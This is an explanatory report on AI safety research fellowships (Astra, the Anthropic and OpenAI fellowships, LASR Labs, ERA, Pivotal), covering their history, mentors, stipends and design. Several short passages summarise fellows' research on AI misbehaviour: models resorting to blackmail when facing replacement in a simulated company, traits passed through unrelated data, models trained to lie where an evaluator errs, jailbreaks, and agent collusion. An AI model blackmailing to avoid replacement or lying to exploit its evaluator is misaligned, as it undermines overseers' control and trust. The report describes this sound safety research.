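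By June 2026, Constellation listed 34 mentors in strategy and governance and 11 in empirical research. Thirteen of the strategy and governance mentors were from Coefficient Giving, and five of the empirical mentors worked at Redwood Research. The strategy list was fairly broad, with people from think tanks, new nonprofits and the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. The empirical list was narrower, and Constellation still did not include agent foundations among that stream's topics, so the 2023 complaint would apply about as well today.

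Constellation emphasizes jobs more than MATS did in its early years. It says that over 80% of Astra's first cohort now work full-time in AI safety, and the forum post *Astra Fellowship—apply by May 3rd* says the program is "especially proud" of being a pipeline into such work. Constellation expects many fellows to join organizations that take part in Astra. It introduces others to other employers and advises those who want to start an organization on matters such as hiring and fundraising. If the first cohort had 20 people, 80% would be 16, and some of them would probably have found such jobs without Astra.

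In Astra's first round, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean worked with Kokotajlo on a scenario that became *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast of how AI might develop over a few years, and they went on to co-found the AI Futures Project. Michael Chen worked with METR, the nonprofit that ARC Evals had become, and joined its policy team straight afterwards. Shlegeris mentored Aryan Bhatt, who now leads a team at Redwood Research, where Shlegeris works. Constellation chose these stories to advertise the program, so they are unlikely to be typical. Three of these alumni, Lifland, Dean and Bhatt, were on Astra's 2026 list of mentors.

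Constellation will probably run another round of the Astra Fellowship. *Astra Fellowship 2027* (Isaac O, 2026) advertised a fully funded five-month program at Constellation on September 16, 2026, just after the current round began. In its own call for the empirical stream, Constellation invites people to register their interest in the next cohort but gives no dates or pay. The September 2026 terms are the best available guide to what the next cohort will be offered.

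### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, started its own fellowship in early 2025. Anthropic says more than 200 people have taken part. Fellows do four months of empirical research, aiming to produce something public, such as a paper. Anthropic's researchers pitch project ideas, and the fellows choose one and shape it with their mentor. Applicants don't need a PhD, publications or earlier work in machine learning.

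In January 2026, Anthropic offered fellows a stipend of $3,850 for a 40-hour week (£2,310 in Britain and 4,300 Canadian dollars in Canada), almost twice what Astra pays. Fellows also get about $15,000 a month for compute. Applicants go through a reference check, technical assessments, interviews and a research discussion. They must already have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada and live in that country during the program. This excludes many people whom MATS or Astra could bring to Berkeley on a visa.

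Some of the fellows' projects concern how AI models might go wrong. In one, fellows put 16 models from different companies into a simulated business, where each could send emails on its own and see sensitive information. When a model faced replacement, or a conflict between its goals and the company's, it sometimes resorted to harmful behavior such as blackmail. In another, fellows found that a model can pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it. A "teacher" model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers acquired the preference. Harmful tendencies could spread the same way, but only when teacher and student started out as the same model.

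Other projects have been directly useful to Anthropic. One fellow developed a method for responding quickly to new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Given only a handful of examples, the method could block whole classes of similar attacks. Anthropic says this work became a key part of its safeguards for deploying more capable models.

The program has expanded well beyond its original subject. By May 2026, according to the Indian magazine Business Today, it had separate tracks for AI safety, AI security, reinforcement learning, machine learning systems and performance, and economics and policy. The reinforcement learning and systems tracks are for strong engineers who want to train and debug large language models at scale. An AI company needs these skills whether or not it does safety research, so the program as a whole is no longer a safety fellowship, though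 its safety track still is.

Anthropic says that over 65% of fellows have published work from their fellowship. Business Today reported that more than 80% of fellows in earlier cohorts had produced papers or other public technical work. Both figures could be right, because papers often appear months after the research ends, which lowers any percentage that includes recent fellows. The two sources may also define publication differently.

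### The OpenAI Safety Fellowship

OpenAI announced a similar program on April 6, 2026, as a pilot running from September 14, 2026, to February 5, 2027 (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI invited researchers, engineers and practitioners from fields including computer science, social science and cybersecurity. The program's priority topics included safety evaluation, the oversight of AI agents and severe misuse. Fellows work with OpenAI mentors and are expected to produce a substantial piece of research, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset, by the end of the program.

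OpenAI put the details of pay in its application form. Exame's *OpenAI lança programa de bolsas para engenheiros e pesquisadores* (2026) reported a stipend of $3,850 a week and up to $15,000 a month for compute. Anthropic had been offering the same stipend since at least January. Such an unusual figure suggests copying, though both companies could have reached it independently by dividing a $200,000 annual salary into weeks and rounding up slightly. That seems less likely because they also offer the same amount for compute and both run their fellowships with Constellation.

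The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) criticized the timing of the announcement, which came hours after The New Yorker published an investigation of OpenAI. The magazine reported that OpenAI had dissolved two teams working on the risks of advanced AI and no longer listed safety among its most significant activities in its tax filings. The Next Web noted that the fellowship has outside researchers work on safety at arm's length from the company and does not rebuild those teams.

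OpenAI may well have chosen the day with the article in mind, since the reporters had contacted it beforehand. It is much less likely to have created the program in response to the article, because it had already arranged workspace at Constellation. The Next Web's other objection is harder to answer. An outside fellow with a five-month project can't replace a permanent team that sees a company's unreleased models and can object to its plans. The fellowship could still be useful for training people, which wasn't those teams' job.

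### How Constellation and the companies divide the work

Constellation is an independent nonprofit research center in Berkeley. Besides Astra, it offers a Visiting Fellowship of three to six months for people who already work full-time on AI safety, a three-month residency for generalists, and office space and support for new organizations. It already had a building, a staff and a community of researchers when Anthropic and OpenAI needed a place to host their fellows.

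Constellation also seems to handle much of the administration of the companies' fellowships. OpenAI's announcement gave applicants a Constellation email address for questions about applying. Applicants to Anthropic's program used a Constellation form, according to *AI Safety Fellow*, a listing on a website about effective altruism. The companies provide the mentors and the research questions, and OpenAI also gives its fellows credits for using its models. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor Constellation's calls for Astra applications state who pays the company fellows' stipends, or whether those fellows get one of Constellation's research managers.

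The table compares the terms that the three programs offered for the autumn of 2026.

| | Astra | OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Anthropic Fellows Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | September 14, 2026, to February 5, 2027 | September 14, 2026, to February 5, 2027 | Four months from late September |
| Deadline | May 3 | May 3 | Rolling |
| Workspace | Constellation, or LISA for fellows based in Britain | Constellation | Shared offices in Berkeley and London |
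| Remote work | In rare cases | Yes | Yes, within the US, Britain or Canada |
| Stipend | $8,400 a month | $3,850 a week | $3,850 a week |
| Compute | Up to $15,000 a month in the empirical stream | Up to $15,000 a month | About $15,000 a month |
| Visas | J-1, or F-1 with work authorization | J-1, or F-1 with work authorization | No sponsorship |

OpenAI's dates and deadline come from its own announcement. Constellation's calls for Astra confirm the May 3 deadline and the months, September to February. The exact days for Astra come from Granted AI, a grants database that reproduces text from Constellation's website. Granted AI isn't a very careful source, since it lists November 6 as the date Constellation would send out acceptances. That is nearly eight weeks after the program began, so it must be left over from the previous round. But its start and end dates fit the months Constellation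 gives and match OpenAI's to the day.

Constellation's list of mentors shows how closely the programs fit together. In the spring of 2026, Constellation listed Joe Benton of Anthropic and Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak of OpenAI as Astra mentors. By June it had added a note that all three were taking part through their own companies' fellowships, which it ran "in collaboration with" the companies. They continued to mentor in the same building, but under a different program's name.

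Astra and the OpenAI fellowship share a host, a calendar and probably much of their administration, so they are closer to two branches of one operation than to two separate programs. They should count as one design decision in explaining why so many fellowships look the same. The Anthropic program has its own length and start dates, which makes it a little more separate, but it is hardly independent. Perez, who mentored in both MATS and Astra in 2023, was among the Anthropic program's potential mentors in 2026.

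### What changes when the host may be the employer

Over 35% of fellows from Anthropic's past cohorts have joined the company to work full-time on AI safety. Business Today reported that between 25% and 50% of fellows in earlier cohorts had received job offers, but that Anthropic doesn't guarantee anyone a position. A fellowship lets the company judge a candidate better than a usual job interview would, because it can watch them do research for four months before deciding. The fellow also finds out what the work is like. Redwood Research had already recruited staff from MLAB in much the same way.

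MATS and Astra fellows can also end up working for their mentors, as Bhatt did, but those mentors belong to many organizations. A fellow who disappoints one mentor, or dislikes how one laboratory works, still has other potential employers in the same building. In a company's program, all the mentors work for the company, though a fellow who uses a shared office like Constellation will at least meet people from elsewhere. Anthropic says it has helped many more fellows find full-time safety work at other organizations but doesn't give a number.

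A single host also limits what fellows can study. Anthropic says its fellows work on questions that match its overall research priorities, while MATS could spread its places across mentors with different agendas. A company has less reason to pay for research on an approach it doesn't believe in, or on whether companies like it should be building their AI systems at all. Astra's independent places in strategy are better suited to that kind of question.

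OpenAI gives its fellows no access to its internal systems, and Anthropic's fellows mainly use open-source models and public interfaces. This protects the companies' secrets and makes the results easier to publish and the experiments easier for other researchers to repeat. It also means that fellows generally can't study a model before its release or check whether a company follows its own safety procedures. In this respect they are in much the same position as MATS fellows, even though their mentors work inside the company.

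Fellows also have a conflict of interest. A fellow who hopes for a job at the company has a reason to avoid findings that would embarrass it, and the mentor who hears about a problem may also be asked to recommend the fellow. The confidential coaching at MATS in 2023 addressed a smaller version of this conflict. Anthropic does promote unflattering research, including the blackmail experiments, which found harmful behavior in models from several companies. But it chooses which projects to promote, and there is no record of the projects that fellows decided not to propose.

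In October 2026, Anthropic opened applications for two more fellowships that come even closer to ordinary employment. Business Today's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships* describes four-month contracts at the company's San Francisco headquarters, from January 12 to May 8, 2027. One fellowship is for scientists and engineers with a PhD, and the other is for researchers in subjects such as philosophy, economics and law. Fellows will earn between $100,000 and $167,000, compared with about $65,000 for a safety fellow over the same period. They will build tests and training material to help Claude reason better about hard problems in their fields. Anthropic says it already uses the work of an earlier group of more than 20 science fellows to train Claude. Like the safety fellows, these fellows have a cohort and work with Anthropic's researchers every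 week, but their main task is to improve the company's product.

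## LASR Labs in London

London AI Safety Research (LASR) Labs pays people to spend 13 weeks in London writing a research paper in teams of three or four. Each team shares one supervisor, whereas a MATS mentor usually guides fellows individually. LASR Labs grew out of student projects at Oxford.

### From an Oxford student group to Arcadia Impact

A student group for technical AI safety started at Oxford in January 2022. It ran talks, taught AGI Safety Fundamentals (the course from which MATS had drawn its first participants) and organized supervised research projects called "Labs". According to *AI Safety University Groups*, AI safety researchers at Oxford were to mentor the projects that summer. In *Establishing Oxford's AI Safety Student Group*, a forum post from September 2022, the organizers reported that Labs needed an expert supervisor for only about an hour a week. They thought this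 small time commitment was especially useful if a shortage of mentors was holding the field back. The founders of MATS worried about the same shortage, but they responded by choosing participants more strictly.

The organizers didn't say in that post what Labs was modeled on. They knew something of the Berkeley programs, since at least two people who first heard of AI safety at the organizers' events had gone on to MLAB, Redwood Research's bootcamp. In an online discussion that autumn, an Oxford organizer said Labs was much like the projects of a student machine learning club at Berkeley, which often lead to published papers. But the organizer was replying to someone who had recommended the club as an example, and didn't say that Oxford had copied it. AI Safety Camp had also put beginners into research teams since 2018, though without a supervisor for each team. The organizers could have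 taken the idea from any of several places or thought of it themselves.

By 2023 AI Safety Hub was running a program called Labs. Open Philanthropy described AI Safety Hub as a new organization for building the AI safety movement, directed by Julia Karbing. Charlie Griffin published the results of the 2023 round and posted both 2024 calls for applications. The first call, in April, announced that Labs was now LASR Labs and had moved into LISA, the shared office that MATS used for its extension. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Hub Safety Labs* and *LASR Labs Fellowship Program* record its support for the program under both names.

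A participant in the 2024 round thanked "Erin and Charlie", presumably Erin Robertson and Charlie Griffin, for finding the supervisors. By September 2025, when *LASR Labs* (Riggs and Robertson, 2025) invited applications for the following winter, Griffin was supervising one of the teams.

LASR Labs now belongs to Arcadia Impact, a London charity that was known as London EA Hub until about the start of 2024. When Arcadia announced its new name, it supported university groups and ran an office, but LASR wasn't among its projects. The charity's profile on the job board Escape the City, *Arcadia Impact*, now lists LASR among its initiatives. LASR gave applicants its own email address until September 2025 and an Arcadia address in its call for summer 2026. LASR may have changed hosts between those dates, or earlier if it kept its old address after the move.

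Since 2024, LASR's organizers have told applicants about MATS and three similar programs, PIBBSS, Pivotal and ERA. They present these as alternatives and don't credit any of them with LASR's design. The organizers clearly knew what the other programs were doing by 2024, but LASR's team format was already two years old.

### The unpaid round of 2023

The 2023 round lasted 12 weeks, and participants could work part-time or full-time. AI Safety Hub didn't pay them because it lacked the money. This probably kept some people out, since even among former MATS scholars only about a third would have taken part without pay.

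Twenty-two people took part, in five teams with one supervisor each. At least one supervisor, Francis Rhys Ward, was fairly junior. He had been a PhD student the year before, when he also helped run a student AI safety group. A program that can use PhD students as supervisors has many more people to ask than one that relies on established researchers.

| Project | Supervisor | Participants | Status in November 2023 |
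|---|---|---:|---|
| Deception in language models | Francis Rhys Ward | 5 | Under review |
| Collusion between AI agents | Lewis Hammond | 4 | Accepted, MASec workshop at NeurIPS |
| How a method for finding a model's hidden knowledge works | Nandi Schoots | 4 | Accepted, SoLaR workshop at NeurIPS |
| Ways of specifying goals in reinforcement learning | Joar Skalse | 4 | Under review |
| What language models learn from reinforcement learning | Bogdan-Ionut Cirstea | 5 | Accepted, SoLaR workshop at NeurIPS |

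LASR later reported that four of the five teams had papers accepted at NeurIPS workshops or at ICLR. The fourth accepted paper was presumably one of the two still under review in November. NeurIPS and ICLR are two of the leading machine learning conferences. A workshop is a smaller event attached to a conference, and it is usually easier to get a paper accepted there than at the main conference.

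Ward's team trained language models using an evaluator that made systematic mistakes and so sometimes rewarded false answers. The models learned to lie, and larger ones learned to lie only in the cases the evaluator got wrong. The team also checked whether the models' other answers were consistent with the lies, and found that the models did not always "believe" what they had said. Skalse's team did purely theoretical work on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it. Some goals can't be expressed as a simple reward, so the team compared 17 ways of specifying a goal and ranked them by how many tasks each could express.

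Some of the projects had limitations that may reflect the lack of time and money. Cirstea's team found that a model trained with rewards tends to rely on the features of the text it could already pick out most easily. But the largest model they used was GPT-2 Large, which was four years old and tiny by 2023 standards, and they acknowledged that the finding might not hold for more capable models.

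AI Safety Hub started the program mainly to help people begin working on AI safety, and its organizers wrote that the quality of the research was a pleasant surprise. LASR Labs now puts the research first, describing the program in its call for the 2027 round as "built for research output".

### From a list of projects to a paper

The program now lasts 13 weeks, and everyone works full-time at LISA. Participants spend the first week, which the organizers call week 0, learning about possible research projects and considering how each might reduce the risk from AI. They then say which they prefer, and LASR sorts them into teams. The week is meant to develop "research taste", the ability to tell which questions are worth working on. In 2024, LASR Labs planned to offer about 12 projects. Five teams produced papers that summer, so more than half of the projects must have been left out. Participants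 now compare only "a handful", which gives them less practice at rejecting ideas.

The teams have the other 12 weeks to carry out the project and either submit a paper to a workshop or conference or publish it online without peer review. LASR has also asked for a blog post to accompany the paper. LASR's staff manage the projects and help participants stay productive, much as research managers do at MATS. In 2024, everything the staff offered was optional except "accountability", their term for keeping participants to their plans.

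LASR Labs used to teach more of the basics. Its 2024 program included machine learning lessons and pair programming, and applicants needed only "some" machine learning experience. Since the summer 2025 round, it has asked for machine learning engineering experience. It no longer offers the lessons, and its support for 2027 includes advice on automating research with AI.

Schoots's 2023 team is a good example of how a project can fit into this amount of time. AI Safety Hub gave every participant that year, including the team's four members, Ian Fan, Hugo Fry, Seamus Fallows and Jamie Wright, one of their top-rated projects. The team studied Contrast Consistent Search (CCS), an existing method meant to detect whether a language model internally treats a sentence as true, regardless of what it outputs.

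To use CCS, researchers give a model the same question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". They record the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes each version. They then train a probe, a simple program that reads the activations and estimates the probability that each version is true. Since exactly one version is true, the two probabilities should add to one, and they shouldn't both be close to a half. Researchers can train the probe to meet these two conditions without giving it the correct answers.

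The team wanted to understand what such a probe finds. The activations for each version can be treated as a point in space, so every question gives a pair of points. The team looked for a direction along which the midpoints of these pairs vary little between questions, but the two points in each pair are far apart. Probes trained this way pointed in much the same direction as CCS probes, which helps explain what CCS detects.

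The team acknowledged a weakness in their version. They could choose one of its settings only by checking against the correct answers, but the main advantage of CCS is that it doesn't need those answers. They also had to leave tests on more models and datasets for later. The SoLaR workshop accepted the paper. The team published a separate blog post on attacks that make language models answer questions badly. CCS became less accurate under these attacks but still worked fairly well.

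The team finished in 12 weeks partly because it started from a published method and asked one specific question about it. Later teams have had more success with publication. NeurIPS workshops accepted all five papers from 2024, and LASR Labs reported in its call for summer 2026 that the NeurIPS conference had accepted half of the papers from spring 2025.

### Sharing a supervisor

The Oxford organizers' estimate of an hour a week suggests that teams can save supervisors a lot of time. At that rate, a supervisor with a team of four would spend 15 minutes per participant. MATS planned for mentors to spend one or two hours a week with each scholar, which is four to eight times as much. But the Oxford figure comes from student projects in 2022, and LASR's supervisors may well do more. One participant, whose comments LASR Labs used to advertise the next round, described a supervisor who was "very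 hands-on". A supervisor who spent an hour a day with a team of four would give each person more time than many MATS mentors do.

Teams can also do more ambitious experiments. Four people working full-time for 12 weeks put in 48 weeks of work, while a MATS fellow working alone puts in 12. LASR tells applicants that a team can be more rigorous for this reason. Members can also check each other's code and answer each other's questions, so a busy supervisor is less of a problem. But 20 people in five teams can test only five ideas. If an idea is bad, four people lose most of their time in the program, and LASR doesn't advertise an extension in which they could make it up.

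LASR participants have less control over their research than MATS fellows, who are expected to take over the choice of direction from their mentors. They choose from projects that supervisors and staff have prepared, and then have to agree with their teammates about what to do. Ward's project, for example, continued from a paper in which he and others had defined deception in AI systems. Participants practice choosing between questions in the first week, but get little practice at coming up with one. A person who wants to lead their own research would probably learn more from a good individual mentor, while someone hoping to join an existing research team might learn more at LASR.

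A paper by four people and a supervisor is also weaker evidence of what any one of them can do. LASR tells applicants that the program will give them a published result and evidence that they can do research. The paper does show that a participant helped to finish something, but an employer can't tell from it who had the main idea, who ran the experiments and who fixed the mistakes. A paper by one fellow and a mentor has the same problem, but fewer people share the credit. Every team had a paper accepted in 2024, so acceptance didn't distinguish one participant from another either. An employer would learn more by asking the supervisor, who has seen the participants work together for three months. One former participant, Felix Hofstätter, was on Ward's team in 2023, and by 2026 he worked at Apollo and was on LASR's list of supervisors.

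### The round that starts in January 2027

The next round runs from January 11 to April 9, 2027. Applications closed on September 20, 2026, and LASR plans to send offers in November after a skills assessment and an interview. It has no fixed experience requirements. Past participants have included undergraduates, engineers with ten years at Google, and people with PhDs in chemistry or physics who had never worked on AI safety.

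Participants will receive £15,000 for living expenses, as well as food, office space and flights. LASR listed no stipend in 2024, only travel and meals, and then paid £11,000 from the spring of 2025 until the summer of 2026. The new stipend is about £1,150 a week, or $1,500 at $1.30 to the pound. MATS will pay $1,600 a week over almost the same dates and will also cover housing, so LASR is still less generous.

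In 2024, LASR participants from abroad had to arrange their own visas, but LASR now helps them get one through Britain's Government Authorised Exchange scheme. LASR opened applications before it had chosen the supervisors for the round. Recent supervisors have come from Google DeepMind, Apollo, British universities and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models.

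## ERA in Cambridge, Pivotal in London and programs in continental Europe

LASR Labs tells its applicants about two programs, ERA in Cambridge and Pivotal in London. ERA grew out of the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI), and Pivotal grew out of the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI, after Switzerland's country code, CH). Both initiatives held their first summer programs in 2021, a few months before MATS took its first participants.

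### Two summer programs older than MATS

Nandini Shiralkar, a student at the University of Cambridge, founded CERI as a project there. ERA dates its start to April 2021. CERI ran its second fellowship, a ten-week program, in 2022. While preparing for it, Shiralkar wrote that her team had reviewed the previous summer's program and developed "a completely different model". According to nandini (2023), in *Introducing the Insights of an ERA Forum Sequence*, a post Shiralkar published under her first name, the program would have supported just over 60 fellows by the end of summer 2023. The 2022 and 2023 rounds account for about 55 of them, so the first round was probably small.

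CHERI started with a small grant. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) lists $34,064 for Naomi Nederlof, who became CHERI's director, to run a six-week summer research program on global catastrophic risks for Swiss students. The fund also funded SERI and AI Safety Camp in that round. One of the fund's guest managers was Evan Hubinger, who became the first MATS mentor later that year. This overlap suggests how few people were involved in all these programs, though it doesn't show that Hubinger helped design CHERI.

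CHERI soon needed more money. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues explained in *July 2021* that other summer programs had run out of room and referred four students to CHERI, which was willing to take them but didn't know whether it could pay them. The fund provided another $11,094. Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund, thought that leaving some students unpaid could create an "unhealthy dynamic" in the cohort.

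Neither program could have taken its original idea from MATS, which didn't exist yet. Stanford's SERI is a much more likely source, because it had run a summer program since 2020. Both programs' names also resemble SERI's, and such an arbitrary resemblance is good evidence of contact. When CERI's fellowship became ERA, ERA said that people kept confusing CHERI, CERI, SERI, BERI and LERI. An abstract of the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative's *Goals* (2021) describes CHERI as mirroring similar efforts in the United States and Britain, but the abstract is AI-generated, so it adds little by itself.

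The organizers in Cambridge and Switzerland therefore probably copied Stanford's summer program rather than MATS. MATS began at the same Stanford initiative, SERI. If all three programs took their basic form from SERI, or from the Oxford fellowship whose staff helped SERI in 2021, that shared source is enough to explain why they are similar.

CERI's 2022 model complicates the argument a little, because Shiralkar's team developed it around the time of the first MATS round or soon after. But MATS then had one mentor and asked participants for ten hours a week, so it would not have been much help in planning a residential program for 20 or 30 people. Cambridge also had its own model in the paid internship at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Several CSER researchers mentored CERI fellows that summer, according to CSER's *CERI Fellows 2022* (2022).

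A common ancestor can also explain one difference from MATS, which started with the mentor. SERI had asked its summer applicants for project proposals. CERI likewise chose its fellows first, then helped them develop their ideas and found each a suitable mentor. ERA and Pivotal seem to have kept this arrangement for a while, and Pivotal was still using it in 2024.

### ERA's research managers and its narrower subject

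In December 2022, ERA announced that it would run the fellowship as a separate nonprofit project, while CERI went back to being a student group. A reader thought it was a mistake to drop "Cambridge" from the organization's name and lose the prestige. ERA replied that it might want to run a similar program elsewhere, and that it would keep "Cambridge" in the name of the 2023 fellowship.

Open Philanthropy had already paid for the 2022 program with a $509,543 grant, which Longterm Wiki's *Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative* dates to March of that year. Open Philanthropy's *Existential Risks Alliance Cambridge Fellowship* records another £661,720 for the program under its new name. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, was ERA's fiscal sponsor, as BERI was for MATS.

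The Cambridge program was selective from early on. In the summer of 2022, it received about 650 applications for 24 places and accepted fewer than 4% of applicants, while MATS accepted a third. But the Cambridge program was looking for less experienced people, and more than 60% of its fellows that year were undergraduates.

ERA's application was also long. A reader of its announcement suggested starting with a shorter form, because hundreds of people had put in hours of work and received no feedback. A team member replied that they had made the form long to help applicants explore the field and organize their thoughts. Another reader, who had been through the process, agreed that writing a proposal was useful in itself but admitted they might be biased. MATS, by contrast, asked long questions to protect mentors' time.

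In the summer of 2023, ERA shortened the fellowship to eight weeks and took 31 fellows, who worked on AI, biological risks, climate change, nuclear weapons and a few other subjects. nandini listed a research manager for each area. These managers chose the fellows in their area and met every fellow weekly to discuss the project and career plans. Fellows also had a mentor from outside ERA. Trinity College's *Aspiring existential risk researchers complete summer fellowship programme* (2023) explains that applicants outlined a project and, if accepted, refined it with a research manager, who helped them find their mentor.

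ERA therefore had research managers slightly before MATS, which first tried them that autumn. The jobs differed slightly, because MATS created the role to help mentors who had already chosen a direction for their scholars, while ERA's fellows arrived with their own projects and needed help developing them before a mentor was involved. MATS might have heard about ERA's managers, but it seems more likely that the two programs came up with the role independently, since both relied on busy outside researchers and the role at MATS began with a single mentor's scholars.

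The two programs also had similar deadlines in 2023. ERA asked fellows for an abstract at the end of the first week, explaining how their project would reduce existential risk. Fellows presented their work in week 5 and again at a symposium in week 8, when their final work was due. The research plan and symposium at MATS served much the same purposes, and the closing talks may go back to the Oxford fellowship of 2020. The practice of asking fellows why their research matters is harder to trace, because anyone hoping to prevent a catastrophe would probably ask that.

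By 2025, ERA had renamed the program the ERA:AI Fellowship and limited it to catastrophic risks from AI, so applicants could no longer propose work on nuclear weapons or climate change. This made the program more like MATS, which had always been about AI, but growing interest in AI among applicants and funders could easily explain the change without any influence from MATS.

### Pivotal's move from Geneva to London

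The Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI) ran its last fellowship in Switzerland in 2023. It planned eight weeks in Geneva, from July 3 to August 27, and particularly wanted fellows interested in governance because it had close connections with policy organizations (Swiss Existential Risk Initiative, 2023). The following spring, CHERI changed its name to Pivotal Research and moved the fellowship to LISA, the London office that also housed the MATS extension.

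A reader asked why Pivotal would leave Switzerland for London, which already had many similar projects. The reader thought London offered better access to people, but that Pivotal would be less distinct from ERA and MATS there and would be leaving a part of Europe that had fewer opportunities. Pivotal Research (2024) largely agreed with both points. It moved mainly because few people in Switzerland worked on global catastrophic risks. It had also learned from running fellowships outside the established centers that a seasonal program is a poor way to create a new center, because most fellows leave when the program ends.

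In London, Pivotal was mostly looking for a community of other researchers. Finding mentors was less of a concern, since it expected most meetings with them to take place online wherever the fellows were. MATS, by contrast, argued for Berkeley because its organizers wanted scholars to work near mentors as well as peers. Pivotal's own experience supports the point about seasonal programs, although three summers in Switzerland were not a long trial, and a project that stayed open all year might have done better.

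Pivotal also changed its leadership. Nederlof became an adviser, and one of the two new directors was Tilman Räuker, who had been ERA's research manager for technical AI safety the summer before. The 2024 fellowship had research managers who helped fellows revise their proposals, find mentors and plan their careers, much as ERA's had done. CHERI, as Pivotal was then called, had been trying to hire several research managers, according to a notice posted by Tilman, presumably Räuker. The role appeared at Pivotal at about the time Räuker moved there, which suggests that the influence came from ERA rather than MATS.

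ERA also recruited staff from its former fellows. Hanna Pálya and Oscar Delaney worked together on screening orders for synthetic DNA as CERI fellows in 2022. A year later, both were managing ERA's biosecurity fellows. Former fellows know how their own program worked and may repeat its practices without thinking of it as copying.

Open Philanthropy supported the program before and after the move. It recommended two grants totaling $286,500 to CHERI, and Open Philanthropy's *Pivotal Research Summer Research Fellowship 2024* records CHF 354,860 (about $396,000) for the first London round. The stated purpose of the grants in both places was to support students researching global catastrophic risks.

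Pivotal added several features after it began sharing an office with MATS scholars. It started running two cohorts a year in 2025, and by then it also offered extensions. Applicants for summer 2026 had to complete a separate section for each mentor they chose, and shortlisted applicants then did a work task specific to that mentor. Within two years, Pivotal had moved from finding mentors for people's proposals to a mentor-centered selection process close to that of MATS.

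The table gives the earliest known date for each feature, which in some cases may have existed sooner.

| Feature | MATS | ERA and CERI | Pivotal and CHERI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | Late 2021 | Summer 2021 | Summer 2021 |
| Research managers | Autumn 2023 | Summer 2023 | Summer 2024 |
| Extension | After summer 2022 | Not listed for summer 2026 | 2025 |
| Two cohorts a year | 2022 | 2026 | 2025 |

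MATS had the extension and the second yearly cohort about three years before Pivotal did. MATS's influence is a reasonable explanation for both, since Pivotal knew from the start that the MATS extension was in the same building. But Pivotal could also have added an extension after listening to its fellows, who had only nine weeks to finish a paper. The switch to applications for particular mentors is a little harder to explain without MATS, because Pivotal had used a different method for years, and it worked.

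### Pivotal's and ERA's terms in 2026

Pivotal held its seventh fellowship from February 9 to April 10, 2026. Harvard University advertised it to students with a stipend of £6,000 to £8,000 for the nine weeks, plus meals and help with travel, housing and compute. That is about £670 to £890 a week, compared with about £560 in 2024. At $1.30 to the pound, even the higher figure is a little less than the $1,250 a week that MATS offered that summer.

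The eighth round ran from June 29 to August 28, again at LISA. Pivotal planned for about 25 fellows, who would each meet weekly with a mentor and a research manager. Strong projects could continue for up to six months with funding, mentorship and workspace. Pivotal had accepted 70% of extension applicants in one recent cohort and about 90% in the next. At those rates, fellows who want an extension can more or less expect one, so they can plan projects that take much longer than nine weeks.

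Pivotal Research typically admits about 3% of applicants. It shortened its application for this round after building a calculator to help people decide whether applying was worth their time. Most people should need less than an hour for the main form and 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor. Pivotal pays $1,000 to anyone who recommends a person it accepts, up from $100 in 2024. It doesn't need referrals to fill its places, so it presumably hopes to reach good candidates who would not otherwise apply.

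Pivotal's main fellowship now concentrates on AI, and in 2026 Pivotal announced a separate Frontier Biodefense Fellowship. ERA also added a fellowship on AI and biosecurity, over the same ten weeks as its main program, July 6 to September 11. Both organizations had moved away from biology as a general subject before creating these separate fellowships. MATS added its first track on biological risks that autumn.

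ERA fully funds its fellows and has tracks in technical AI safety, AI governance and technical AI governance. The last of these covers the technical knowledge and tools that governments would need to make rules work, such as ways to check whether a country is keeping to an agreement to limit the training of powerful models.

| Track | Winter 2026 fellows | Summer 2026 fellows |
|---|---:|---:|
| Technical AI safety | 9 | 7 |
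| Technical AI governance | 10 | 8 |
| AI governance | 7 | 9 |
| Total | 26 | 24 |

These numbers come from ERA's *Our Winter 2026 Fellows* and *Our Summer 2026 Fellows*. About two-thirds of the fellows in each cohort were in one of the governance tracks, so ERA differs from MATS in more than size. In the summer technical track, Nicholas Grabar studied whether a model's internal activity reveals that it has detected a test. Joshua Obayomi, in technical governance, asked whether reinforcement learning makes it cheaper to train a model across many locations, which could make training harder for inspectors to find. In the governance track, Darryl Slabe worked on when a company should be criminally liable for dangerous AI. The boundaries between tracks are loose, though, and Mia Baker's recommendations on British labor policy were under technical governance.

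ERA's fellows have also changed since 2022. The summer 2026 cohort still included undergraduates, but it also included a former adviser to the office of Spain's prime minister and a woman who had spent a decade at Google. Another fellow, Jazon Szabo, had a PhD on AI alignment and had already completed both LASR and MATS. ERA welcomes applications from anyone, but by accepting people like Szabo it also gives researchers a place to continue work they have already begun.

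### Mentored research and taught courses on the continent

AI Safety Camp and CHERI's fellowship used to give newcomers research projects in continental Europe, but neither meets there anymore. People from the continent can still apply to the British programs. ERA's winter 2026 cohort, for example, included a master's student from ETH Zurich and a researcher from the University of Antwerp.

*Lisbon AI Safety Hub Foundations of AI Safety Fellowship 2026* (Mercy, 2026) describes an eight-week, in-person program in Portugal for students and working professionals. Although it is called a fellowship, it is probably a taught course, since its name refers to the "foundations" of the subject. If so, it is more like the reading course from which MATS recruited in 2021 than like MATS itself.

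The Talos fellowship, which two of ERA's summer 2026 fellows had joined earlier, is harder to classify. Baker describes it as a fellowship in EU AI policy. Zoe Tzifa-Kratira worked there on policy proposals to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored if they stop reasoning in readable text. Her work seems similar to research, but a policy program may mainly train people for government jobs, and writing a proposal doesn't necessarily involve a mentor. Both women went on to ERA, so they evidently thought they could still benefit from a mentored research program.

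Courses should be easier to start in a new city than research fellowships, because one teacher can take a whole group through existing material. Online mentoring makes fellowships somewhat easier to start, but it doesn't give fellows colleagues to work with after the program ends, which was Pivotal's problem in Switzerland. A year-round local group could start with a course and add research projects once enough former students had stayed nearby. The Oxford student group that led to LASR Labs grew in much this way, although it had a large university and several experienced researchers close by.

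## SPAR and PIBBSS, which changed the format

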